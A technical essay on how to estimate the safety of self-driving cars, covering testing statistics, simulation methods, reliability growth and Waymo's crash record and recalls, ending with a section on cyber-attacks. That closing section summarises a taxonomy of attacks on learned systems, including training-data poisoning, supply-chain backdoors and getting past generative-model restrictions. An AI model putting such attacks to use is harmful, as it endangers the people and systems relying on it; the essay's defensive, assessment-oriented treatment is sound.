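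Testing for very rare failures can still take too long when many copies of a system run at once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer that may fail once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also considered testing faster than real time by skipping the idle time between inputs. A system that receives one input a day could complete the necessary tests in 1.32 years if each took a tenth of a second, but a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so it has little idle time to skip.

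If observing the system cannot provide the necessary confidence, most of that confidence must exist before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini looked for other sources and found each weak on its own, including a team's past success. If a team's last ten products all met the target, an observer who began with no opinion should estimate an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will too, which leaves an 8% chance that it will miss. That risk may be acceptable for a washing machine, but not for a safety-critical system.

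Other engineers have often cited this work as proof that testing cannot support claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. In their twenty-year retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny having proposed any such number. The limit depends on the system, what other evidence exists and how much testing somebody will pay for.

### Starting with some confidence

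Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how they built it and what earlier checks found. Bayes' theorem is the standard way to combine this knowledge with test results. Before the tests, the assessor writes down how probable each possible failure rate seems, and afterwards uses the theorem to update these probabilities with the results.

Estimating a failure rate with Bayes' theorem requires a starting probability for every possible rate. An assessor may have good reason to be 90% sure that the rate is below some target, but nobody has good reasons for probabilities across the whole range. Analysts usually fill in the rest with a curve that makes the mathematics easy. When tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the curve they choose.

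Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial prior, which has two parts:

- There is a probability θ that the failure rate is no worse than ε, the target the engineers aimed at. This θ is the assessor's prior confidence.
- The failure rate is certainly no better than some tiny floor, such as 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, because a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect.

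Infinitely many complete curves fit these two statements. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the tests, so any other curve that fits would leave the assessor at least as confident.

After a clean record, the worst curve has only two points. It puts all of θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the target, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the bound that the assessor hopes to establish. A car at the second point is only barely inadequate, so it is the inadequate car most likely to produce a clean record, whereas a much worse car would soon have killed someone and been ruled out.

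The assessor now has to compare only two cars, and Bayes' theorem gives

confidence that the rate is no worse than p = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this equal to c and solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[ c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

In the main example of Zhao and colleagues, p is the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and ε, the rate the engineers have aimed for, is 100 times lower. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who begins with 90% confidence already gives odds of 9 to 1, so the driving only has to improve them by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1. The natural logarithm of 2.1 is about 0.75, and dividing it by p − ε gives 69 million miles. An assessor who begins with 10% confidence gives odds of 1 to 9, so the driving has to improve them by a factor of 19 × 9, or 171. The logarithm is then 5.14, which gives 476 million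 miles.

The table adds three more starting points from the same formula.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Factor by which the odds must improve | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 171 | 476 million |
| 50% | 19 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4.75 | 144 million |
| 90% | 2.1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 1 | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs almost exactly the RAND mileage, while one who starts with 95% doesn't need any test driving. The higher starting figure reduces the mileage because the assessor is relying mostly on whatever justified that prior confidence.

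Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a separate safety subsystem with no learned parts, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers could verify the subsystem by conventional methods and look up how often similar subsystems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be sound. This is reasonable in principle, but 90% confidence that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers is a lot to have before its first day on a public road, and it is hard to see how anyone could have justified it for Uber's car.

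The method also requires much more driving if someone dies during the test. By the general version of the formula, one death raises the requirement for an assessor who began at 90% from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The worst curve now puts the 90% on a nearly perfect car, which would be very unlikely to cause even one death, so the death is strong evidence that the car is inadequate. For a test with 43 deaths and a slightly stricter bound, Zhao and colleagues get 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by the classical method. No amount of driving without a death can support a bound tighter than ε, because the assessor never claimed to know anything about rates below ε.

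For less demanding uses, a small company could do enough testing. If a farm vehicle in a restricted area is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles, and its makers are 90% sure that they have achieved one failure in 10,000, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough. The classical formula requires about 3,000.

### A new version or a new city

A clean record is evidence about one version of the software in one set of surroundings, but companies keep changing both. Zhao and colleagues extended their method to cover such changes by having the assessor add a second judgement, φ, the probability that the new version, or the old version in a new city, is no worse than before.

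Suppose the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, those miles count for it too, and it needs no more. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80%, it needs another 170 million, well over twice the original requirement.

This result, in which the assessor could apparently do better by discarding the old record, arises because the assessor starts from different beliefs about the two versions. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the engineers' target, but has claimed only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. If the same 90% confidence is justified for the new version directly, 69 million miles is enough. An assessor therefore has to look for independent reasons to trust each release, and even an update that repairs a known fault does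 not automatically justify 99% confidence.

A very long record for the old version eventually weakens the case for the new one. The record becomes overwhelming evidence that the old version was superb, and the remaining worry is that the new one is not.

All these calculations also assume that trials are independent, which is often doubtful. A car in thick fog, for example, may make several mistakes in a row. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow the assessor some doubt about independence and again look for the worst case. They find that in some circumstances further failure-free testing lowers confidence, and that a clean record can support less confidence than one with a few failures. If failures come in clusters, a long clean stretch may only mean that the first cluster has not occurred yet, while a few scattered failures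 are evidence against clustering. They advise assessors to check before testing that they have enough prior confidence, since testing is otherwise futile.

### Making rare failures common

A simulator can test a car over a billion miles without hurting anybody, but plain simulation is wasteful when failures are rare, because almost every run is uneventful. The relative error of an estimated failure rate is roughly 1/√(Np), where N is the number of runs and p is the probability of failure per run, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 failures. If a car fails in one run in a million, that means 100 million runs.

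Importance sampling is a way to get the same answer from far fewer. The tester changes the simulator so that dangerous conditions come up often, and then corrects for the change by giving each failure a weight. If P(x) is the probability of the conditions x in ordinary use, and q(x) is their probability in the altered simulator, then

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all the runs that failed

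A hypothetical car fails whenever a pedestrian steps out from behind a van while the low sun is shining into the camera, and never otherwise. The pedestrian and the low sun each occur in one run in 1,000, independently of each other, so the car fails once in a million runs. The tester alters the simulator so that each occurs in half of the runs, and a quarter of the runs then end in failure. To correct for the change, the tester gives each failure a weight of (1/1,000 ÷ 1/2)², or four in a million. A quarter of that is one in a million, the true failure rate. Estimating this rate with a 10% error takes about 300 runs in the altered simulator, compared with 100 million in the original.

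The trick worked because the tester already knew what made the car fail. Suppose the car also drives into floods, which causes another failure once in a million runs. If the altered simulator never floods the road, the tester will still report one failure in a million, with an apparently small error, when the true rate is two in a million. If it floods the road once in a billion runs, the estimate will nearly always be just as wrong. If a flood does appear in a set of 300 runs, its weight of 1,000 will push the estimated probability above three, which is impossible. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful output from language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

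Drawing some of the runs from ordinary conditions gives partial protection. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, calls the combination a defensive mixture. If half the runs are ordinary, no weight can exceed two, so one strange run cannot ruin the estimate. But the ordinary half will still include the flood only once in a million runs.

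Real traffic has too many variables for anyone to choose the altered conditions by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) had a neural network choose them by controlling the cars around the one under test. Most of the time these cars drove as cars do in recordings of real traffic, but at selected moments the network could make one do something awkward, such as cut in, with a probability that it learned. Crashes are so rare that the network would have had almost nothing to learn from, so the researchers removed the moments when no crash was close, which in one comparison discarded 99.3% of the time steps.

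In their basic experiment, the simulated car drove 400 metres at a time on a two-lane highway. It crashed about 1.6 times in ten million drives in ordinary simulated traffic and about 3.2 times in a thousand in the altered traffic, so the average crash had a weight of roughly one in 20,000. After weighting, both simulations gave the same crash rate, but the ordinary one needed 190 million drives to reach the chosen precision and the altered one needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with virtual traffic.

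More recent work adds a guarantee about the result. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich and colleagues, 2026) starts with a set of conditions that a simplified model classes as safe, and tests it against a more realistic model. As DNV describes the procedure, a statistical model first learns roughly where safe conditions give way to unsafe ones, and chooses each new test near that boundary. The tester then samples from a defensive mixture that concentrates on the dangerous side, weights the results, and computes an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. A regulator would want a bound like this, whereas Feng's method gives an estimate. Dietrich's method gave tighter bounds than plain simulation for an adaptive cruise control and for a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Both are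 much simpler systems than a car in city traffic.

Another approach, subset simulation, breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. A tester might first estimate how often a car comes within ten metres of another, then how often those cases reach five metres, and so on down to a collision. If each of six steps happens one time in ten, the collision has a probability of one in a million, yet each step is common enough to measure easily. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked people who test driving systems about academic methods, found that some testers already use similar techniques. They complained that the methods work poorly when a scenario has very many variables.

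### Searching for the likeliest failure

Testers sometimes want to know how a system is most likely to fail before they measure its exact failure rate. Adaptive stress testing searches for that failure with a learning program that adds small disturbances to a simulation, step by step, and receives a score for each run. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability to the score, so less likely disturbances lower the score more. A run that ends without a crash also loses a large number of points, and loses more the further the vehicle stayed from crashing. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, the most probable series of disturbances that ends in a crash gets the best score.

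Researchers had mostly tried such methods on simple driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck, and the disturbances were errors in the truck's perception of that vehicle's position. Simulation with random errors produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs.

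By the failure-free formula, 2,000 runs without a collision show with 95% confidence only that the truck crashes in fewer than one run in about 670 under those errors. This is an upper limit rather than a crash rate, and a truck could meet it and still be very dangerous. The 94.6% measures how often a program trained to cause crashes succeeds, so it is not a crash rate either.

The collisions that stress testing caused were also much alike. The program found one trick that worked and repeated it, which Warner and colleagues call mode collapse. They compared stress testing with a method that trains a generative model, of the kind used for images, on series of errors, keeps the 30% that came closest to a collision, and trains again. This method caused collisions in only nine of 300 runs, but they were more varied, and the errors behind them were far more probable than those that stress testing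 had found. So stress testing did not find the most likely failure on this truck, although it is designed to search for it. The truck could still have braked in time in five of the nine collisions, so those five are the most useful to its engineers.

### What the simulator leaves out

The obvious weakness of all this is that a simulator can only produce failures that its builders made possible. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, by which they mean unbiased relative to their simulation of natural traffic. If nobody in that simulation pushes a bicycle across a dark road, the faster method produces an estimate sooner, but the estimate still excludes the risk of hitting someone who does.

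The truck experiment has a similar limit. Its disturbances change the perceived position of another vehicle, but not how the software classifies it. In Tempe, the decisive problem was a classification that kept changing, so a search for position errors alone would have missed it. Testers have to choose which disturbances to include, and the lists of failure modes described earlier are a good source.

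A car's true failure rate is the rate of failures that the simulator can produce plus the rate of those that it cannot. A billion extra runs will measure the first rate more precisely but won't improve the estimate of the second. To put a bound on the second, a tester has to drive on real roads, and for deaths that again means driving hundreds of millions of miles.

In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini made much the same point about fast computers. Simulation had made very long tests practical, so the number of tests was no longer the main source of doubt. The main questions were now whether the simulated surroundings were right and whether the software that marked each run as a pass or a failure could be trusted. Researchers have not always taken these questions seriously. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some published evaluations for reporting a failure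 rate without evidence that it reflects the real world, and some for counting many near-copies of one failure as separate failures.

Testers can check a simulator against events that are common enough to measure on real roads, such as hard braking and near misses. If it gets their frequency wrong, there is no reason to believe its estimate of deaths. If it gets them right, that is encouraging, but the rare events may still have other causes. Driving a real car on a track with virtual traffic around it removes the doubt about how the car steers and brakes, but not about how other drivers behave. DNV accepts that its bound holds only if the simulator is close enough to the real system and the assumed operating conditions are appropriate. It argues that a conditional result is still useful when people can examine the conditions.

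The objection also applies unevenly. Simulation is much better at showing that a car is unsafe than at showing that it is safe. Engineers can replay a simulated crash, look for the cause and perhaps stage it on a track, and they lose little time if it turns out to be an artefact. If the simulator produces no crashes, they have nothing to examine.

An assessor can still use clean simulated miles to support the prior confidence used in the method of Zhao and colleagues, but that confidence has to allow for the simulator being wrong. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the simulator leaves out something serious, and cautiously places no confidence in the car in that case. The simulated miles can then justify a prior confidence of at most 80%, however well the simulated car performs. At 80%, the car needs 144 million real miles without a death, compared with 69 million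 at 90%.

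## Does finding and fixing failures make a system more trustworthy?

Counting trials without a failure assumes the system doesn't change, but engineers usually fix the causes of the failures they find, as Uber did after Tempe. Repairs should improve the system, and a company that has spent years repairing its cars may reasonably want credit for that. How much credit it deserves depends on whether the repairs work and how many other causes of failure remain.

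### A ceiling on the remaining failure rate

Bishop and Bloomfield (1996), in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, worked out a ceiling on how often a program will fail after a period of use and repair. Suppose a program contains a fault that causes λ failures an hour on average. The chance that the fault has caused no failure after T hours is exp(−λT), which means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −λT. If the fault has caused a failure, engineers have removed it. If it hasn't, it still adds λ to the failure rate. On average, then, its contribution after T hours is

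λ × exp(−λT)

The table gives the result for three faults after 1,000 hours of use.

| The fault causes a failure once in | Chance that it survives 1,000 hours | Expected contribution afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 0.005% | One failure in 2.2 million hours |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | One failure in 2,718 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | One failure in 101,000 hours |

The frequent fault has almost certainly shown itself and gone, and the rare one hardly matters because it is rare. The worst fault lies between them. Calculus puts it at λ = 1/T, where the expected contribution is 1/(eT). No fault can contribute more than that, so a program that started with N faults has an expected failure rate of at most

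N/(eT)

For example, a program that began with 50 faults and has run for 10,000 hours should fail no more than once in about 540 hours. Engineers can calculate this ceiling at release, before any failures, if they can estimate N, the number of faults the program starts with. For ordinary software, they can estimate N from the number of lines of code. Pai (2002) notes in *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* that the ceiling no longer holds if the program contains more faults than they estimated.

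The derivation also assumes that people keep using the program in the same way, and that engineers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. It further assumes that repairs don't add new faults or change how often the remaining ones cause failures.

Bishop and Bloomfield argue that some violations of these assumptions matter little in the long run. A bad repair may add a fault, but the same ceiling applies to the new fault, with T counted from the day of the repair. If people start using the program for something new, T restarts from zero for that use, and the failure rate may jump before it falls. Poor diagnosis has a more lasting effect, because if each fault has to cause d failures before engineers remove it, the ceiling is d times higher.

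The theory fits the records that Bishop and Bloomfield examined fairly well. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 faults between them, most intervals between failures were longer than the worst case. The one that fell far short came from a fault that a correction had introduced. A telephone exchange sometimes did more than ten times better than the worst case, and its poor results after long use seem to have come from installations at new sites. However, they set the number of faults, N, for the exchange at one and a half times the number already known, so the worst case was not a true prediction made at release.

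The ceiling is much harder to apply to a neural network. The network has no lines of code from which to estimate N, and it is often hard to separate one fault from another. Retraining also changes many of the network's weights, so a repair may alter behaviour unrelated to the failure.

### Two fleets with the same failure rate

In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a Carnegie Mellon engineer who specialises in self-driving cars, gives an example of how much N, the number of possible surprises, matters. Two fleets each meet a dangerous surprise about once in a million miles. One fleet has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once in 100 million miles. The other has 100,000, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. Both fleets drive a billion miles, and their engineers fix whatever goes wrong.

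| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Possible surprises (N) | 100 | 100,000 |
| Different surprises met in a billion miles | Practically all | About 1,000 |
| Expected failure rate after repairs | One in 22 billion miles | One in 1.01 million miles |
| Ceiling, N/(eT) | One in 27 million miles | One in 27,000 miles |

The expected rates are the sums of λ × exp(−λT) over each list. The same billion miles of driving and repair makes the short-list fleet about 22,000 times safer but the long-list fleet 1% safer.

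The ceiling is correct for both fleets, but it is useless to the long-list engineers because their cars' failure rate was already 37 times lower than the ceiling before the first repair. The long-list fleet would have to drive 100 billion miles to bring its failure rate down to one in 2.7 million miles, a rate the short-list fleet reaches after 100 million miles.

A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare events, taken together, make up a substantial share of the total. In the talk, Koopman tentatively suggested that surprises on real roads follow this pattern. If so, a company could find and fix failures for a very long time without making its system much safer.

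### Estimating what has not happened yet

Engineers do not know how many ways their system can fail, but they can get some idea from how often incidents repeat. Many kinds of failure probably remain undiscovered if nearly every incident is new, and few if nearly every incident resembles an earlier one.

The chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised while breaking codes in the Second World War and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. If a company has sorted 200 incidents into kinds, and 30 of those kinds have occurred only once, the chance that the next incident will be of an unseen kind is about 30/200, or 15%.

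If Koopman's fleets both put off repairs until the end, each will record about 1,000 surprises in its billion miles. In the short-list fleet, almost every kind will have occurred several times, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be new is close to zero. In the long-list fleet, about 990 of the 1,000 will be one-offs, so that chance is 99%. If engineers repair every kind they have seen in the long-list fleet, about 990 failures per billion miles will remain, or one in 1.01 million miles, as shown in the table.

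The two calculations agree because they contain the same expression. A fault with rate λ causes exactly one failure in T miles with probability λT × exp(−λT), which is T times its expected contribution to the remaining failure rate in Bishop and Bloomfield's theory. So the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the miles driven, estimates the failure rate that will remain after repairs. Engineers can calculate this without knowing N.

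Estimating how often new kinds of failure will occur requires a record from before the repairs, such as all the incidents under one software release, because a successful repair prevents a kind from occurring twice. The estimate also depends on how the incidents are sorted. Filing "ignored a traffic officer at night" and "ignored a traffic officer in rain" separately produces more one-offs than filing both under "ignored a traffic officer". The estimate covers only how often new failures will occur, which is little guide to how much harm they will do.

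### Robotaxi crash statistics

The practical results of fixing failures are easiest to see at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because it publishes the mileage that outsiders need to calculate crash rates. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

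| Crashes involving | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 82% | 357 |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 841 |
| Injury in a collision with a pedestrian | 93% | 87 |

The 95% figure implies about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo counts its crashes, regardless of fault, using reports it must file with the federal government. The human benchmark comes from police reports, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the benchmark to allow for the 32% that people don't report to the police.

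The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities it covers gets much snow. It also pools every version of the software. It counts a crash only if something touches the Waymo car, so it would miss a crash that a Waymo caused between two other vehicles. Police data on human drivers have the same gap.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, provide an outside check. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. They removed the robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of raising the human figures to allow for unreported crashes. They read the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and discarded duplicates and non-crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car, which left 736 incidents. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported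 22% of these to the police. Sixty-four of those crashes involved driverless Waymo cars, which had driven about 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 68% (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). They had 81% fewer crashes with injuries, which is very close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. Since the two methods correct for unreported crashes in different ways, the agreement is a good reason to believe both. It isn't fully independent confirmation, though, because IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

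The advantage varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where it had driven little, its rate was 3% higher. There were only three collisions with cyclists, so Waymo's true rate for these could be anywhere from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it.

Deciding which crashes people would have reported is a matter of judgement. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Human crash rates include crashes by drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues say that beating those rates does not make a car "safe". They also limit their results to the cars they studied, so the results don't show that another company's cars do as well.

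These figures do not show that repairs made Waymo's cars steadily safer. Three months and 50 million miles earlier, Waymo (2026) also reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes. But cumulative figures change slowly, and Waymo was expanding into harder surroundings such as airports, so keeping the reduction steady may itself be an achievement. Repairs can also prevent only some of the crashes that other drivers cause. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or might have been the main contributor in only ten of the 64 crashes. In 13 of the 15 two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the other vehicle ran into the Waymo.

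### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. IIHS found none in 50 million miles of Waymo driving. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average about one in that distance and have none about a third of the time. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo's fleet is less dangerous.

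By June 2026 such a fleet would have been in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, so at most about three were fatal, apart from any for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. If none was fatal, that would be strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If all three were, a fleet no better than human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of having three or fewer. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that figure applies only if nobody dies.

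Waymo also cites indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, since speeding and drunk driving cause many deaths and Waymo's cars do neither. But human drivers had caused all of these crashes, so the simulation could not reveal mistakes that only a robotaxi would make.

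### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would sometimes drive on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded its stop arm. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. A robotaxi recall can involve only a software update and the related paperwork.

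Evidence already suggested that the update had not solved the problem. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, the Austin school district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, including one on 1 December. The NTSB is investigating further incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because a majority of the incidents in its earlier investigation happened after the 17 November update (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query is not a finding against Waymo, which says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

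Most of the incidents came after the update, but the update may still have helped, because Waymo's fleet was growing and school officials had begun to look out for its cars. To judge the update, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. The later incidents do show that the update failed at least some of the time, so the assumption that engineers remove a fault at its first failure does not hold here. If every fault took 20 failures to remove, the ceiling on the failure rate of Koopman's short-list fleet would rise from one failure in 27 million miles to one in 1.4 million.

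### Closed freeway lanes

A similar problem appeared on freeways in 2026. The Washington Times (2026), drawing on Waymo's recall filing, reported that the company's cars entered construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of them drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo began installing a correction on 16 June.

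*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, and that three more cars did so on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's motor vehicle department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide.

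Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo had no permanent fix for this problem, and the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. The other recall concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that problem before it filed the notice.

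It is hard to say whether the closed-lane incidents in autumn were the same failure as those in spring. If they were, the June repair did not work. If they had a different cause, the repair may have worked and Waymo has found another failure. The Good–Turing estimate would also differ depending on whether Waymo's engineers classified the autumn incidents as a repeat or a new failure.

The incidents also came in clusters. Every car runs much the same software, and a lane may stay closed for hours, so one car after another can make the same mistake at the same place. Human drivers vary more, but they have to learn one at a time, while a repair that works reaches the whole fleet within days.

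Keeping the cars off freeways is crude, but it works immediately, even if no one understands the fault. Waymo also chose an interim remedy in May 2026, when it found that its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The hazard may return when Waymo lifts such a restriction. For faults that appear only on freeways, T in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula has to count only freeway miles, so hundreds of millions of miles on city streets do not lower the ceiling.

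### A good record with a persistent failure

Waymo's crash statistics do not contradict its recalls, because the two mostly cover different events. Driving past a school bus counts as a crash only if the car hits someone, and Waymo reported no collisions from either the school-bus or the closed-lane problem, so neither worsens its crash record. The freeway incidents could not have affected the published comparison anyway, because it covers only surface streets.

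Even a failure that injures people may have little effect on the average injury rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in every hundred, and seriously injures a child in one of every thousand illegal passes. That would be one serious injury in a billion miles. Human drivers on Waymo's streets have a serious crash about once in five million miles, so the extra injuries would reduce Waymo's 95% advantage by only about half a percentage point. The cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still be worse than them for children getting off a bus. We do not know whether they are, because human drivers pass stopped buses too, and comparing them requires a human violation rate as well as a count of the cars' violations.

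Waymo's record gives some evidence of which of Koopman's fleets it resembles. Its cars have had about one serious crash in 90 million miles from all causes, so unknown surprises cannot be causing many serious crashes on the streets where it now drives. But within a year it has issued recalls over school buses, floods, construction zones and police hand signals, so there are clearly more surprises to find.

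Koopman has become more pessimistic since 2018. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman argues that the number of rare situations is infinite for practical purposes, partly because ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. For example, a person resting a hand on a fixed stop sign is a pedestrian who may want to cross, but a person holding a stop sign on a loose pole is a construction worker, and the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign around. Koopman also warns that retraining may not fix a known failure, citing a news report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. Koopman suspects that the cause is training one large network to do all the driving, but calls this speculation.

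An infinite list need not be dangerous if the items left on it are rare enough in total. Koopman agrees, but asks whether companies can catch enough of them for people to tolerate the rest. Koopman thinks reaching that point is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. This seems too pessimistic for city streets, where the crash statistics are already good, but the freeway incidents make it more plausible for new kinds of road.

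In the meantime, companies have human assistants who advise cars remotely in uncertain situations. This helps only if the car's software detects the uncertainty and requests advice, which it will not do if it assigns high confidence to driving past a school bus. The assistant also needs time to understand the scene.

### Checking that a repair worked

A known failure is much easier to test for than an unknown one. To check a repair for school buses, a company only needs to count its cars' encounters with stopped school buses. Suppose the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 200 before the repair. By the failure-free formula, about 600 encounters without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. The encounters would have to include different streets, weather and light, since a car might stop correctly for an empty bus in a car park and still misjudge one in traffic.

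People outside the company can rarely do this calculation. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA withheld the total number of school-bus incidents. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues recommend that the government require mileage reports by month and location. For a fault like this one, a regulator would also need the number of school buses.

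## What do cyber-vulnerabilities change?

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles. Their record is good evidence about how they handle situations that arise in ordinary traffic, but much weaker evidence about how they handle a situation somebody has arranged to make them fail. An attacker can cause a rare event instead of waiting for it, and can repeat it if it works.

### Rare failures on demand

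Suppose a car's software has a flaw that ordinary driving would expose once in a trillion miles. Waymo's fleet would have had about a one in 3,700 chance of encountering it by now. By the failure-free formula, ruling it out would take 3 trillion miles, roughly what all American drivers cover in a year. The flaw hardly matters as a source of accidents, but if someone discovers what triggers it and can put that trigger beside a road, every car with the flaw will fail as it passes.

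The statistical argument fails because the failure rate in the formula is per mile of ordinary use, and an attacker changes the mix of situations the car encounters. Importance sampling also changes this mix in a simulator, but the tester corrects for the change afterwards, which nobody can do for an attack on a real road.

Having many copies makes this worse, because a trigger that works on one car in a fleet will probably work on all of them. An attacker who gets hold of a copy can also practise on it without the operator seeing the failed attempts.

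An assessor therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on learned components, provides the usual vocabulary. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it misbehave, or extract private information from it. Generative models add a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting past the restrictions on what the model will produce. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and may only be able to send it inputs and see the results. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but researchers assume it when they want to find the worst case.

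The table arranges the main attacks by where they enter the system.

| Point of attack | What the attacker must control | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Some of the examples, such as pages on the public web | The component learns a wrong or hidden behaviour |
| Model and supply chain | A model or software library that the developer downloads | The product contains the attacker's backdoor from the start |
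| Sensors | The signal that reaches a camera, radar or lidar | The system detects things that are absent or misses things that are present |
| Inputs | An object or message that the system has to interpret | The system misreads it |
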